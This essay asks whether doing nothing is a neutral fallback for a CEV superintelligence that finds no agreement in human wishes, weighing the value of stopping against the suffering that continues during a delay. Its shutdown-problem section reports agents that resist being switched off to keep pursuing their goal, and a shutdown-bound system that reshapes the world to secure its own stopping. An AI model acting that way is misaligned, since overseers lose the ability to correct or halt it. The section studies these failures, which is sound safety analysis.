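# Is doing nothing a neutral fallback when a superintelligence finds no agreement in human wishes?

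## What the superintelligence looks for, and the ways it can do nothing

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, proposes what a superintelligence should do. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human or human institution at nearly every task. Under the proposal, known as CEV, it would work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, and it would act only where those wishes agree. It would not take orders or follow a list of moral rules written by its programmers.

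People's wishes may not agree, so the designers also have to choose a fallback, which is what the system does when the procedure for finding its goal gives no usable answer. The obvious candidate is to do nothing, which seems modest and seems to be the only option that needs nobody's agreement, because the world carries on. Whether it is neutral depends on what "nothing" means for a machine with that much power and on what "neutral" means, and both words are more ambiguous than they look.

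### What a person would want

Yudkowsky starts with an example in which Fred faces two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. Someone who knows this and gives him box A has done what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in the fuller sense his volition, which is for box B even though his decision is for box A. An extrapolated volition is what a person would want if they knew more, thought longer and were more the person they wish to be.

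In the box example, Fred lacks only one fact, and he would agree as soon as he saw inside the boxes. Other cases require more than supplying a fact. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve, and explains that Steve hurts people and someone has to stop him. Examining Fred's mind shows that he hates Steve and that the explanation is a rationalisation. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Without the hatred, he would be horrified by his own plan. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. This differs from replacing Fred's judgement with a better one because it overrules him by his own standard.

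Yudkowsky does not want people to treat each other this way. If a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, he thinks the friend's decision should stand, because humans extrapolate badly and are too eager to run other people's lives for their own good. He thinks different precautions apply to a machine that can grant any wish, including a fatal one.

### From one person to everyone

CEV applies extrapolation to every living person at once. The system would model each mind in as much detail as the question requires. It would estimate how each person would judge with more knowledge, more time to think and more of the character they wish they had. People form their views with others, so it would also have to estimate how they would influence one another as they grew. Then it would compare the results and look for wishes that people share.

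This doesn't require a perfect simulation. Yudkowsky imagines a system that is 99% confident that a perfect extrapolation would show between 78% and 82% of people agreeing on some proposition. He thinks that might be good enough for emergency help and for choosing a successor. He describes CEV as a starting procedure, and one of the first things it might find is that humanity would prefer a different system, or no such AI at all.

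Yudkowsky's later account of the idea, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, explains why the procedure starts from living people and leaves out animals and the dead. If animals deserve protection, or the dead deserve a say, the living can decide to grant it once their wishes are extrapolated. Living people are also a simple group that includes everyone in the current political process. It also includes children and remote tribes who have never heard of AI, because ignoring them would be unfair even though they cannot object.

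Human wishes are the only test of a right answer in this scheme. *Position* (2026), which proposes a fixed minimum of honesty, accuracy and competence for AI systems, includes the objection that a CEV system would deceive if idealised people endorsed some kindly deception. The fallback matters so much because a pure CEV system, unlike one with a fixed rule, has nothing else to follow when wishes conflict.

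### Coherence, and what weakens it

Coherence is strong, settled agreement among many extrapolated volitions, without strong opposition. It is not a majority vote. In Yudkowsky's example, a mild and confused preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. He also wants coherence to be easier to block than to create.

Three quantities make an extrapolation weaker, and Yudkowsky illustrates two of them with a banana.

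- **Spread** is unpredictability. If the best anyone can say is that there is a 30% chance you will want a banana tomorrow, your volition on the matter is spread out.
- **Muddle** is self-contradiction. You would not want the banana if you got it, and you would complain indignantly if you did not.
- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person you are now. Fred's wish for box B is a short way off. His rejection of the plan to kill Steve is at a medium distance, and a wish that he would find blankly incomprehensible is at a long one.

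Spread and muddle make an extrapolation chaotic, so there may be no definite answer. Distance is a different problem, because a distant wish can be definite and still give present people little reason to act on it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our remote future selves would place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive can follow. Yudkowsky says this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but is probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist. In general, he asks for less agreement to prevent something than to make something happen.

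CEV doesn't specify how much agreement is enough. Yudkowsky proposed rules for turning agreement into influence, but had second thoughts about them in the same essay. He came to see them as possible features of a pleasant future world, and worried that writing them into the starting procedure would make it too hard to replace with something better. A finding of "no agreement" therefore depends partly on people's wishes and partly on where the designers set the threshold.

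### Local failure and total failure

Yudkowsky gives two reasons to expect some coherence in human wishes. Many quarrels rest on factual mistakes or poor reasoning, so better knowledge and more thought would shrink them. Hatreds also tend to point in opposite directions and cancel out, while goodwill like Gandhi's or Martin Luther King's extends to everyone and adds up. This is a conjecture about human psychology, and nobody has run the procedure. Yudkowsky accepts that there may be nothing humanity can be said to want. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a proposal for AI that supports human flourishing, starts from many actors with many aims and does not assume that flourishing extrapolates to one coherent endpoint.

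The failure to find agreement can be partial or total. Arbital's example of a partial, or local, failure is about pizza. If their wishes were extrapolated, nearly everyone would want not to be turned into paperclips (the field's stock example of a pointless catastrophe), but they might never agree on the best toppings. The system should then prevent the catastrophe and let people choose their own toppings. Local failure is not a serious problem for CEV, since the system still has a goal and can stay out of the disputed matter.

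In a total failure, the procedure finds no agreement on anything, not even on survival. In a near-total failure, it finds a few shared wishes, but they are too limited to determine how a superintelligence should use most of its power. The dispute over doing nothing is mainly about these two cases.

A superintelligence might find no agreement in human wishes for different reasons. Individual volitions might be so spread and muddled that hardly anyone has a definite extrapolated wish, or each person might have a clear, settled wish that flatly opposes other people's. The procedure returns no usable answer in either case, but inaction frustrates far more definite wishes in the second. Yudkowsky says the attempt should fail visibly and safely if the result is hopelessly chaotic, though he later came to think that total failure probably means someone has defined "want" badly.

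### Ways of doing nothing

"Never launching" the system still involves running it, because somebody has to run a very capable system to discover that human wishes do not cohere. Launch is better understood as the point at which the programmers let the system act on the world and give up their special control over it. Before then, they can examine the predicted result or appoint what Yudkowsky calls a Last Judge, a person who looks at the prediction and may only approve it or stop it.

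If they decide not to launch, human affairs stay as they were, except that a working system now exists and some people know how to build another. Yudkowsky says this option leaves humanity "no worse off than before."

A system can also suspend itself and call a programmer. That leaves the programmers holding both the unsolved problem and the machine.

Shutting down stops the system but doesn't undo what it has already done, and anyone with the hardware and code can restart it. A clean shutdown is also harder to specify than it sounds. Arbital's *Low impact* describes a system whose goal is to be off and which builds a second agent to make absolutely sure that nobody switches it back on.

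Stopping the system can mean not launching it, suspending it or shutting it down. A system that abstains keeps running and keeps its abilities but does not intervene, so the most capable agent on Earth remains in place, able to act at any moment.

Researchers who try to limit the side effects of AI systems need a baseline, a course of events with which to compare what the system brings about. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, used the world in which nobody ever succeeds in turning the AI on. Others use a world in which the AI is on but takes a do-nothing action, such as outputting an empty string, the example given in *Low impact agency* (2023). Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that these baselines differ because an agent's mere presence can influence its surroundings.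 Armstrong and Levinstein suggest sealing the AI in a box so that people cannot see that it is active. The presence of a superintelligence could have a large effect. A government that knows such a system is running and might act at any time may well behave differently, even if the system never acts.

The effect of doing nothing also depends on what the system was already doing. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI that takes over a car from a human driver on a highway. If the AI then does nothing, the car probably crashes, whereas the human would still be driving if nobody had installed the AI.

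### What "neutral" can mean

A fallback is neutral in the *causal* sense if events go as they would have gone without the AI. Armstrong and Levinstein offer several ways to measure departures from this, of which the simplest is

$$R = \max_w \left| P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X) \right|$$

Here *X* is the event that the AI is turned on, and *V<sub>w</sub>* is the list of values in a possible world *w* for a vast set of measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. *R* is the largest gap, over all such lists, between a list's probability with the AI on and with it off. If *R* is zero, turning the AI on doesn't change what anyone should expect those measurements to show.

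The measurements have to be coarse because, at the level of particles, every action or inaction changes the future. An AI that serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits might swing a close election. Armstrong and Levinstein would still call its impact low, since many small accidents could have done the same. In practice, causal neutrality means making no important and foreseeable difference. Deciding which differences are important is a value judgement, as Arbital acknowledges, so even the causal sense of neutrality is not entirely free of values.

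A fallback is *morally* neutral if it wrongs nobody, which causal neutrality does not guarantee. A reader commenting on Arbital's page about CEV imagines becoming dictator of the world tomorrow and wanting to behave decently. The reader thinks people would justifiably object if the new dictator shared out all resources equally, and would also justifiably object if the dictator did nothing. The comment offers an intuition without an argument, but it suggests that someone who can change everything may have to justify leaving things alone in a way that a powerless bystander does not.

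The *political* sense requires that the fallback impose no contested value. Political philosophers often ask this of a state whose citizens disagree about how to live, but they differ on what it requires. Some hold that the state must affect every way of life equally, and others that it need only avoid justifying its laws by calling one way of life better than the rest. Inaction passes the second test fairly easily if the designers choose it without ranking ways of life. It will usually fail the first, since leaving things alone suits some people much better than others.

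The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term "status quo neutrality" for the habit of treating existing property, entitlements and preferences as the baseline, so that keeping them looks impartial and changing them looks partisan. He rejects this habit and holds that a government needs reasons for leaving things as they are. Bennett (1994), in *Of Gnarled Pegs and Round Holes*, complains that Sunstein stretches the phrase to cover many different things and quietly relies on the status quo himself. This is a fair criticism of how Sunstein uses the idea, but it does not show that existing arrangements are impartial merely because they exist.

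A shutdown can be neutral in one sense but not in another, as the case of ageing shows. Yudkowsky lists ageing among the background rules of the present world and would gladly change it. Suppose a superintelligence could end ageing, finds extrapolated humanity hopelessly split over whether it should, and shuts down. People go on growing old and dying as they would have if nobody had built it, so the shutdown is causally neutral. If political neutrality means affecting each side equally, the shutdown is not politically neutral, because those who think people ought to age get the world they wanted and those who wanted to live longer do not. Whether the shutdown wrongs the people who then die of old age is a moral question that both sides could still argue about after agreeing on every causal fact.

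## The case for stopping when no agreement is found

Yudkowsky argues that if a procedure for finding out what people want proves inadequate, its builders must not force it to produce an answer. They could always get one by lowering the threshold for agreement or leaving out the people who disagree. But they would then have answered a different question from "what does humanity want?", and a superintelligence would act on that answer in humanity's name. When the results are too chaotic, he wants a young system to call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess.

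Most of the case for stopping is that a team can usually start again after it stops, but may not be able to reverse a launch based on a wrong guess. The central claim of Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* is that artificial general intelligence will make it technically feasible to build very long-lived institutions, which could hold some features of society fixed for millions or even trillions of years. If that is right, a mistaken launch could end in lock-in, a state of affairs that later people cannot undo.

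Yudkowsky also thinks CEV needs no separate emergency exit, because people's extrapolated wishes can include shutting the system down. In one of his examples, a system learns to predict people well and then predicts that they would not want a machine without a soul to predict them.

This exit applies only when people agree that they want a shutdown, as they do in his example. When people agree on nothing, they don't agree on a shutdown either, so the designers have to defend it on other grounds.

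### An off switch and no steering wheel

This case for stopping concerns what builders may do with a power that nobody gave them. Before launch, programmers who dislike the predicted result can alter the procedure until the prediction suits them, or they can refuse to go on. Yudkowsky regards altering the procedure as taking over the world and allows only refusal. He treats refusal as an individual's right to withdraw, even from work already begun. The programmers may use that right by dissolving the AI themselves, by holding a vote, or by leaving the decision to a Last Judge.

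He tests such rules by imagining the builders he would least like to see in the job, al-Qaeda programmers who are clever and honestly afraid of ruining the future. He would not want them to keep editing the result until Islam triumphed everywhere, and they would not want an atheist American to edit it to suit himself. Both sides could accept a rule that allows the other only to reject the result, provided that rejecting it leaves the world roughly as it was.

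This is why a Last Judge may not edit the result. Arbital suggests letting no information beyond the "stop" reach the programmers, perhaps by putting the volunteer in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is "stop". This makes it hard for the programmers to steer the next version towards their own tastes, but also to find out what went wrong.

Letting anyone look at the prediction is itself risky. Arbital describes a scenario in which ancient Greeks build a CEV system. If they look, they may recoil from a good future because it contains no glorious deaths in battle, but if they refuse on principle to look, a flaw they never noticed may turn their world into paperclips. Yudkowsky expects any good future to contain something that horrifies present people, much as the America of 2000 would have horrified many Americans of 1800. So a Last Judge will sometimes veto a good future. A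 defender of stopping can accept this as long as a mistaken veto only causes a delay, because a mistaken approval may be irreversible.

### How many attempts

If the system finds no agreement at first, Yudkowsky would let it try again by varying how far it extrapolates people and which of two orders it evaluates their wishes in. If neither change produces agreement, the attempt fails. He wants the search kept this small, and the system should take the first adequate result instead of looking for the best one. A Last Judge should check that the answer makes sense.

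If the builders refuse a result, they may also start again from a different base, such as an idealised generic human with a push towards altruism. Here he allows about three tries. Three is the traditional number of wishes, and he also expresses it as an amount of influence. Picking one of *N* finished results gives the picker log<sub>2</sub> *N* bits of control over the future, so three tries give

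$$\log_2 3 \approx 1.6$$

bits, and sixteen tries would give four. A team that needs more than three is incompetent in his view, even if it goes on to save the species.

The measure is shaky because bits reflect how many alternatives the builders chose between, not how much those alternatives differ. If one of the three results is a paradise for the builders' friends, 1.6 bits is enough to select it.

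Arbital gives a better reason to avoid long searches. After a dozen tries, the definition that passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws the team couldn't see. Suppose every definition a team writes is flawed, and the team catches nine flawed definitions out of ten. After three attempts, the chance that one has slipped through is 1 − 0.9<sup>3</sup>, or about 27%. After twelve it is about 72%. Without some limit on attempts, a team that is supposed to stop if there is no agreement can keep redefining agreement until it finds some.

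### The staged vote

The most detailed procedure that ends in a shutdown is on Arbital's page about CEV. Its target is bad agreement, which is a different problem from missing agreement. Perhaps nine people in ten, even after extrapolation, would be content with a world in which they could create artificial people and hurt them. The people who funded and built the machine would then have to launch something they found monstrous, or else seize control of it. The procedure offers them a way to do neither:

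1. The system extrapolates everyone and works out what their shared wishes would have it do.
2. It extrapolates the contributors alone, weighted by what they put into the project, and works out whether they would accept that result. They get a yes or a no and cannot edit anything. On a yes, the system runs.
3. On a no, it extrapolates everyone again, but leaves out whatever in them would, given unchecked power, disregard other people's wishes and welfare.
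4. The contributors' extrapolated volition votes on this filtered version. On a yes, the system runs.
5. On a second no, the system shuts down safely. The builders rethink, or turn to a fallback they have already agreed on.

The system also deletes some strategic thoughts, so extrapolated people cannot adjust their wishes to get past the vote, and contributors cannot vote no merely because a later version might suit them better. The contributors must judge whether the result is too horrible to allow, regardless of the alternatives.

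Arbital defends the filter by pointing out that someone who would act unilaterally against others has little ground to complain when others leave him out. The argument for the final shutdown is that fairness does not oblige people to run a machine they would regret building.

Suppose an island has ten people, two of whom, Ines and Tomas, built the machine. A wish counts as shared if at least four fifths of those extrapolated hold it (an invented threshold). All ten want protection from a plague. The other eight also want the freedom to make artificial minds and torment them, which appals Ines and Tomas. Both wishes meet the threshold, so both go into the first result. The builders cannot remove the torment and keep the plague protection, so they vote no.

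Suppose the filter removes six of the eight because they would ignore everyone else if they had the power to. (Arbital would remove only the offending part of each person, but removing whole people makes the arithmetic easier.) All four remaining people want protection from the plague, and only two want the freedom to torment artificial minds, which is too few. The filtered result is to prevent the plague and leave the other question alone. The machine runs unless the builders can't tolerate that result, in which case it shuts down and the island loses its plague protection as well.

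Next, suppose five islanders want one future, five want its opposite, and they split the same way over everything else, so no wish gets eight votes. It is unclear what the contributors would then be voting on. If an empty result immediately counts as a failure, the machine stops. If the empty result goes to a vote, Ines and Tomas have to judge a machine that runs and does nothing. They are not allowed to reject it in the hope of something better, and an idle machine is hardly horrible in itself, so they would probably accept it. The island would then have an abstaining superintelligence, even though the procedure was meant to end in a shutdown.

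The filter causes more trouble. Suppose the empty result goes to the filter, and four of the second five are people who would ignore everyone else. Removing them leaves five against one, and five sixths clears the threshold, so the procedure now finds agreement because four people lost their say. That may be a fair remedy for cruelty, but using it to settle disagreement comes close to forcing an answer out of a procedure that gave none. Anyone who wants the machine to stop when wishes conflict should put that shutdown before the filter, and keep the later steps for actual results that look monstrous.

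### Bostrom's shutdown clause

In chapter 13 of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers an AI whose goal is to choose, from the actions morally permissible for it, one that humanity's CEV would prefer. He words the goal so that the AI should "undergo a controlled shutdown" if any of four conditions holds: some part of the goal has no well-specified meaning; we are radically confused about what it means; moral realism, the view that there are moral facts, is false; or we acted impermissibly in creating an AI with this goal.

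Disagreement between people is not one of the four. It could fall under the first, because "what humanity's CEV would prefer" refers to nothing if humanity has no CEV. But that reading fits only a total failure to find agreement, because the phrase still has a meaning when the failure is partial.

Bostrom's clause also has the AI itself judge whether the conditions hold, including whether it was permissible for its makers to build it, whereas under Arbital's procedure a shutdown depends on what the contributors would tolerate. Bostrom means "permissible" in an objective sense. A doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that the patient is allergic may be blameless, but she has still done something impermissible in this sense. Builders could therefore take every reasonable care and still end up with a machine that turns itself off.

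In a note on a closely related proposal, Bostrom says it is hard to see what grave wrong people commit by building a machine that shuts down at once if it was wrong to build it. He adds that the machine must not have committed "mind crime", or harm to conscious beings inside its own computations. He also notes that the builders might still have acted wrongly by passing up the chance to build some other AI.

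### Getting the machine to stop

These plans all need a machine that stops when it should, and a capable system with goals may not. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) presents a theorem from Elliott Thornley about an agent that can press its own shutdown button, leave it alone, or prevent anyone from pressing it. The theorem rests on six assumptions, including that the agent doesn't care about tampering with the button in itself. Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed will reliably prevent anyone from pressing it, while an agent with the opposite preference will press it itself.

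A system that has found no agreement may still resist shutdown, because it may not be certain that none exists. If its goal is to serve shared wishes, and it sees a 5% chance that another year of study would reveal one, it has a reason to keep running and to prevent people from shutting it down. The builders would need to fix a point at which the search ends, and make shutting down at that point part of the system's goal.

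In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) examines a design along these lines, in which a system shuts down automatically once its general capability passes a set level. A system with this aim might first make major changes to the world so that its shutdown plan, or its backup plan, could not fail. People who chose a shutdown to leave the world alone would then not get what they wanted.

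### "No worse off than before"

Yudkowsky's claim that a refusal before launch leaves humanity "no worse off than before" assumes, among other things, that nobody depends on the system yet. Builders can meet this condition by keeping the system sealed off until launch. If they let it run hospitals while the search continued, even a clean stop would take away something people already have.

The knowledge must not spread either, since others who learn how to build such a system might leave out the Last Judge.

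News of the failure could do damage too. Bostrom imagines a member of the Taliban and a Swedish humanist who both accept CEV, each confident that wiser and better-informed people would share their view. If both learn that people would still be divided even then, each loses a reason to leave the decision to a shared procedure. A visible failure shows the builders that something is wrong, but it could also leave the two camps readier to fight over the next machine than before.

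Bostrom's worry about mind crime also applies here. Yudkowsky discusses the possibility that a simulation detailed enough to predict a person would itself be a person. He considers requiring non-sentient simulations, which might make the predictions less accurate or bias them. If the system did create such people during its search, refusing to launch afterward would not undo any harm already done to them.

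Finally, time must not be short. Suppose that things end either well or in disaster. Let *p* be the chance that a launch on doubtful agreement goes well, *q* the chance that a later attempt would, and *r* the chance that some other disaster arrives first. Launching now has a chance *p* of ending well, and stopping has a chance (1 − *r*)*q*, so stopping is the better bet when

$$r < 1 - \frac{p}{q}$$

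If the later attempt is twice as likely to succeed, stopping is better as long as the risk in the meantime is below 50%. If the later attempt is only a tenth more likely to succeed, the limit falls to about 9%. The formula ignores suffering during the wait, which is a separate objection to stopping.

In 2004 Yudkowsky thought the danger in the meantime was very high. He wrote in the same essay that the Earth was "scheduled to vanish in a puff of tiny smiley faces" because of a carelessly built AI trained to make people smile. Just after setting the limit of three tries, he added that continuing past it might be better, despite cries of gerrymandering, than giving up and letting humanity perish.

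This is not necessarily a contradiction. If humanity was already heading for destruction, builders who refuse leave it no worse off than before, though it is disputed whether its earlier condition is the right baseline. Read this way, the claim supports the builders' right to refuse, since refusing does no damage, but gives them no reason to think that refusing is wise.

Arbital deals with the shortage of time by postponing CEV. A project would first build a more limited AI to carry out a set task that ends the immediate danger. With *r* lower, a failed search for agreement would do much less harm, and the team could stop, think and try again. But the first AI would already have changed the course of the world before anyone had worked out what humanity's extrapolated wishes were or whether they agreed.

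## The case that inaction leaves preventable suffering in place

The comparison between launching now and trying again later left out the people who suffer or die during the wait, and the objection to a do-nothing fallback starts with them. In numbered steps, it runs:

1. A superintelligence could prevent a great deal of serious harm.
2. It could do so at little cost to anyone.
3. Its designers know both of these things when they write its fallback.
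4. They choose a fallback under which it will not prevent the harm.
5. Under some other fallback open to them, it would.
6. So the harm that continues is a consequence of their choice, and they owe a justification to the people who suffer it.

"Consequence" here means only that the harm would have ended if the designers had chosen differently. The argument doesn't depend on whether leaving a harm alone is as bad as causing it. People may reasonably ask a lifeguard why she stayed in her chair while a swimmer drowned, even though she didn't cause the drowning.

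The argument is also compatible with inaction being causally neutral, because step 5 compares the fallback with the other rules the designers could have written, not with a world without the AI.

Steps 1 and 2 assume that the designers already trust the system to carry out a goal and only need to give it one. Designers who think the system might kill everyone don't know that it would help. The steps also apply better to a system that abstains than to one that stops, since an abstaining system could start helping tomorrow.

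### What continues in the meantime

Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate* (2025), which uses the UN's population projections, puts deaths worldwide in 2025 at 63.14 million, or 172,975 a day. According to WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows* (2026), 4.9 million children died before their fifth birthday in 2024, and 2.3 million of them were newborns. Severe acute malnutrition directly killed more than 100,000 children and contributed to many more deaths by making children more likely to die of common diseases.

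According to the World Bank's *Poverty* page, 811 million people are living on less than $3 a day in 2026. People also slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year for meat, most of them chickens, according to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization.

If these rates hold, a fallback that lasts a month, a year or ten years leaves the following in place:

| | One month | One year | Ten years |
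|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths from all causes | 5.3 million | 63 million | 631 million |
| Deaths of children under five | 410,000 | 4.9 million | 49 million |
| Child deaths directly from severe malnutrition | over 8,000 | over 100,000 | over 1 million |
| Person-years in extreme poverty | 68 million | 811 million | 8.1 billion |
| Land animals slaughtered | about 7 billion | over 80 billion | over 800 billion |

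The first three rows overlap, so they shouldn't be added together. The ten-year column is rough. Ritchie and Mathieu (2023), in *How many people die and how many are born each year?*, expect annual deaths to rise as the world's population ages, so 631 million is probably too low. The figure for young children may be too high, because their deaths have more than halved since 2000 and are still falling, though more slowly. The World Bank expects more people to be in extreme poverty in 2030 than now unless economic growth per person improves.

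WHO says that cheap, proven measures would prevent most of the child deaths without any new discovery. These include vaccines, treatment for malnutrition and skilled care at birth. Many families can't get them, and children in fragile and conflict-affected countries are nearly three times as likely as others to die before they are five. A superintelligence could plan vaccine deliveries without troubling anybody, but to reach a child behind a front line, it would have to persuade or overpower whoever controls the road. It is not obvious that it could do that "at little cost to anyone".

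Reducing poverty may also require contested interventions. A superintelligence could plausibly make food, energy and medicine much cheaper. But Mahler (2026) points out in *Extreme Poverty* that over half of the world's poor live in countries where poverty is increasing, often because of conflict and weak governance, and fixing a country's government is highly contested. The suffering of farm animals may be easier to prevent, if a cheap substitute for meat could end animal farming without a ban.

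Preventing most of the remaining deaths would require new medicine. *Public health round-up*, reporting WHO's estimates, attributes 74% of deaths in 2023 to noncommunicable diseases, with heart and circulatory disease the leading cause. A system launched today would save few of the people who will die of these diseases this month, because even a finished cure takes time to test, make and deliver. A month's delay still leads to roughly a month's worth of preventable deaths, but they happen later, among people who would have lived if the cure had come a month sooner.

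### How much delay is worth

Bostrom has written two papers on what is lost through delay, and they seem to support opposite conclusions. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he estimated that each second of delay in settling our local supercluster of galaxies loses about a hundred trillion possible human lives, on his most conservative figures.

Bostrom still concluded that safety matters far more than speed. A civilisation might last for billions of years, so a delay of years or decades loses a tiny fraction of its future, whereas extinction loses all of it. By his reckoning, cutting existential risk (the risk of extinction or permanent ruin) by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. By the same ratio, a ten-year search for agreement would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by a millionth of a percentage point, so the 631 million people who would die during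 those ten years have almost no weight in the calculation.

That result depends on giving full weight to people who may never exist. The second paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), considers only the interests of people alive now. Bostrom compares launching a superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If the launch succeeds, rejuvenation medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. At that death rate, roughly 6 million of today's 8.2 billion people would die each year instead of 63 million. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. When the only choice is between launching now and never launching, a launch with a probability *p* of failing increases life expectancy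 if

$$(1-p) \times 1400 > 40$$

which holds for any risk below about 97%. If success added only 20 years to people's remaining lives, the limit would be 33%.

Waiting can make a launch safer, so Bostrom then asks how long to wait. A person's expected remaining years, if the launch happens at time *t*, are

$$E(t) = \frac{1-e^{-m_0 t}}{m_0} + e^{-m_0 t}\left(1-p_0 e^{-rt}\right)\frac{1}{m_1}$$

The yearly death rate is *m*<sub>0</sub> = 1/40 before launch and *m*<sub>1</sub> = 1/1400 after a successful launch. The chance of catastrophe starts at *p*<sub>0</sub> and shrinks at rate *r* as safety work goes on. The first term is the time a person can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until the launch, times the chance that the launch goes well, times 1,400 years.

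Bostrom solves this for the best launch date. Rearranging his solution gives the level of risk at which it is best to stop waiting:

$$p^* = \frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+r}$$

If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, waiting is worthwhile until the risk falls to about 19% (*p*\*). That takes 9.4 years if the risk starts at 50%, but if it starts at 15%, waiting isn't worthwhile. When safety work progresses faster, each year of waiting reduces the risk more, so it makes sense to hold out for a lower risk. At 50% a year, *p*\* falls to about 3%.

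The best delay changes as *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* adds assumptions. The figures below are all for safety progress of 10% a year. Discounting means a year of life counts for 3% less for each year it lies in the future.

| Assumptions | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| With discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
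| Discounting, and life twice as good after launch | no delay | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| The same, but with extra years worth less the longer a life already is | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

In a later version, safety work speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study, then slows as they use up the easier improvements. The best policy is then often to pause for some months or a few years after building the system, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." A CEV system that has searched for agreement and found none is at this stage if its builders have kept it sealed.

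In the model, a pause is therefore very different from permanent inaction. If the danger is that the system will act on a bad account of what people want, and each year of further work makes this less likely, a wait of several years can be justified despite the deaths that occur in the meantime. Once the work stops making progress, further waiting means more deaths with no reduction in risk. Never launching is best only if the risk is high and nothing will reduce it. On Bostrom's numbers, that means a risk above about 97% without discounting, or about 44% with it. A team that stops and tries again could use this model to defend its choice much more easily than a team that leaves its system abstaining forever.

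Waiting also harms some people more than others. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and may not live to see a later one. Giving extra weight to the worst off therefore makes the optimal delay shorter. This matters to whether a long pause is neutral in the political sense, since it suits the young and comfortable best.

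These results warrant caution. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a commenter who appears to be Bostrom writes that he would not endorse the paper's focus on existing people all things considered. He adds that the analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself, and lists many ways a real pause could backfire. The best date could also change a lot if medicine improved without superintelligence. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years would carry about the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years does now. Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is.

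In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58, so under the model he would be more willing to gamble than most people, but he worries about AI killing him before he reaches 65.

Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) helps to explain why the two Bostrom papers reach such different conclusions. Binder weighs the one-off risk of a launch against the continuing risk of disaster without one, and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Selfish people who value their own survival should accept larger risks than that, because they will die eventually anyway, while humanity as a whole would end only in a catastrophe.

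In the 2026 model, everyone wants more years of life, and the only uncertainty is whether the machine will deliver them. This shared goal is the model's largest gap on the question of the fallback, because a system that has found no agreement in human wishes faces people who may not share it.

### Whose standard makes it a harm?

The weak point of the numbered argument is the word "harm" in step 1. If people's extrapolated wishes agree that something should end, a CEV system would act on that agreement without needing its fallback. If their wishes don't agree, designers who call the thing a harm and have the system prevent it are taking a side. Either way, the critic of inaction seems to have no neutral basis for objecting.

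Wishes can fall short of coherence even when hardly anyone thinks a harm should continue. If the designers require 80% agreement, a harm might continue because 75% want it to end and the other 25% are too muddled to count either way. People might also agree that it should end but reject every method of ending it. Or their extrapolated wishes might be too unpredictable. Yudkowsky concedes that this could happen even for emergency first aid, though he guesses that wishes are more likely to converge the more obvious the need. Doing nothing in these cases would not keep the system out of a dispute about whether the harm is bad, because hardly anyone disputes that.

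Inaction can be judged by the wishes of the person it affects. If a starving person would want food on reflection, then going without harms that person, whatever the rest of humanity thinks. This test works well for adults, but Yudkowsky doubts that it works for infants, whose volitions, extrapolated alone, might be too simple to include a wish for rescue as adults understand it. If he is right, someone else has to judge that a newborn's death is bad. This matters because newborns account for nearly half of all deaths under five.

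Arbital argues that there must be some way to help a large group of people, since one could at least give the starving ones a pizza with a topping they like. If a theory of "helping" rules this out because people's wishes aren't perfectly coherent, the theory is wrong. This is a good answer, but it means the builders would be using their conviction about starving people to test their procedure, rather than using the procedure to test their conviction. They would be taking a side. But almost everyone is on that side, and modesty is not a good enough reason for a designer to leave starving people unfed.

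The harder disagreement is over means. Everyone might want the child fed while half refuse to let a machine send food convoys across their borders. A finding of "no agreement" would then be correct about the convoys, but not about whether the child should be fed.

People disagree about whether ageing is a harm at all. Bostrom discusses the "full cup" view, on which it is bad to die before about seventy but not significantly better to live far beyond it. Someone who holds this view should want a much longer delay before a superintelligence is launched, because the old have little to gain and the young might lose their normal share of life in a catastrophe.

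Bostrom rejects the view because he thinks it confuses age itself with the pain, loneliness and frailty that now come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value the time they have left, but it doesn't show that they want centuries more, or that they would want everyone else to have them. A woman might gladly accept another hundred years and still dread a world in which dictators never die of old age.

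The case against inaction can still hold despite this disagreement, but it covers fewer deaths. If noncommunicable diseases cause 74% of the 63 million annual deaths, they cause about 47 million, and the other 16 million or so have other causes. Someone who sees no harm in dying of heart failure at 90 still has to account for most of those 16 million deaths, and for the people who died young of noncommunicable diseases.

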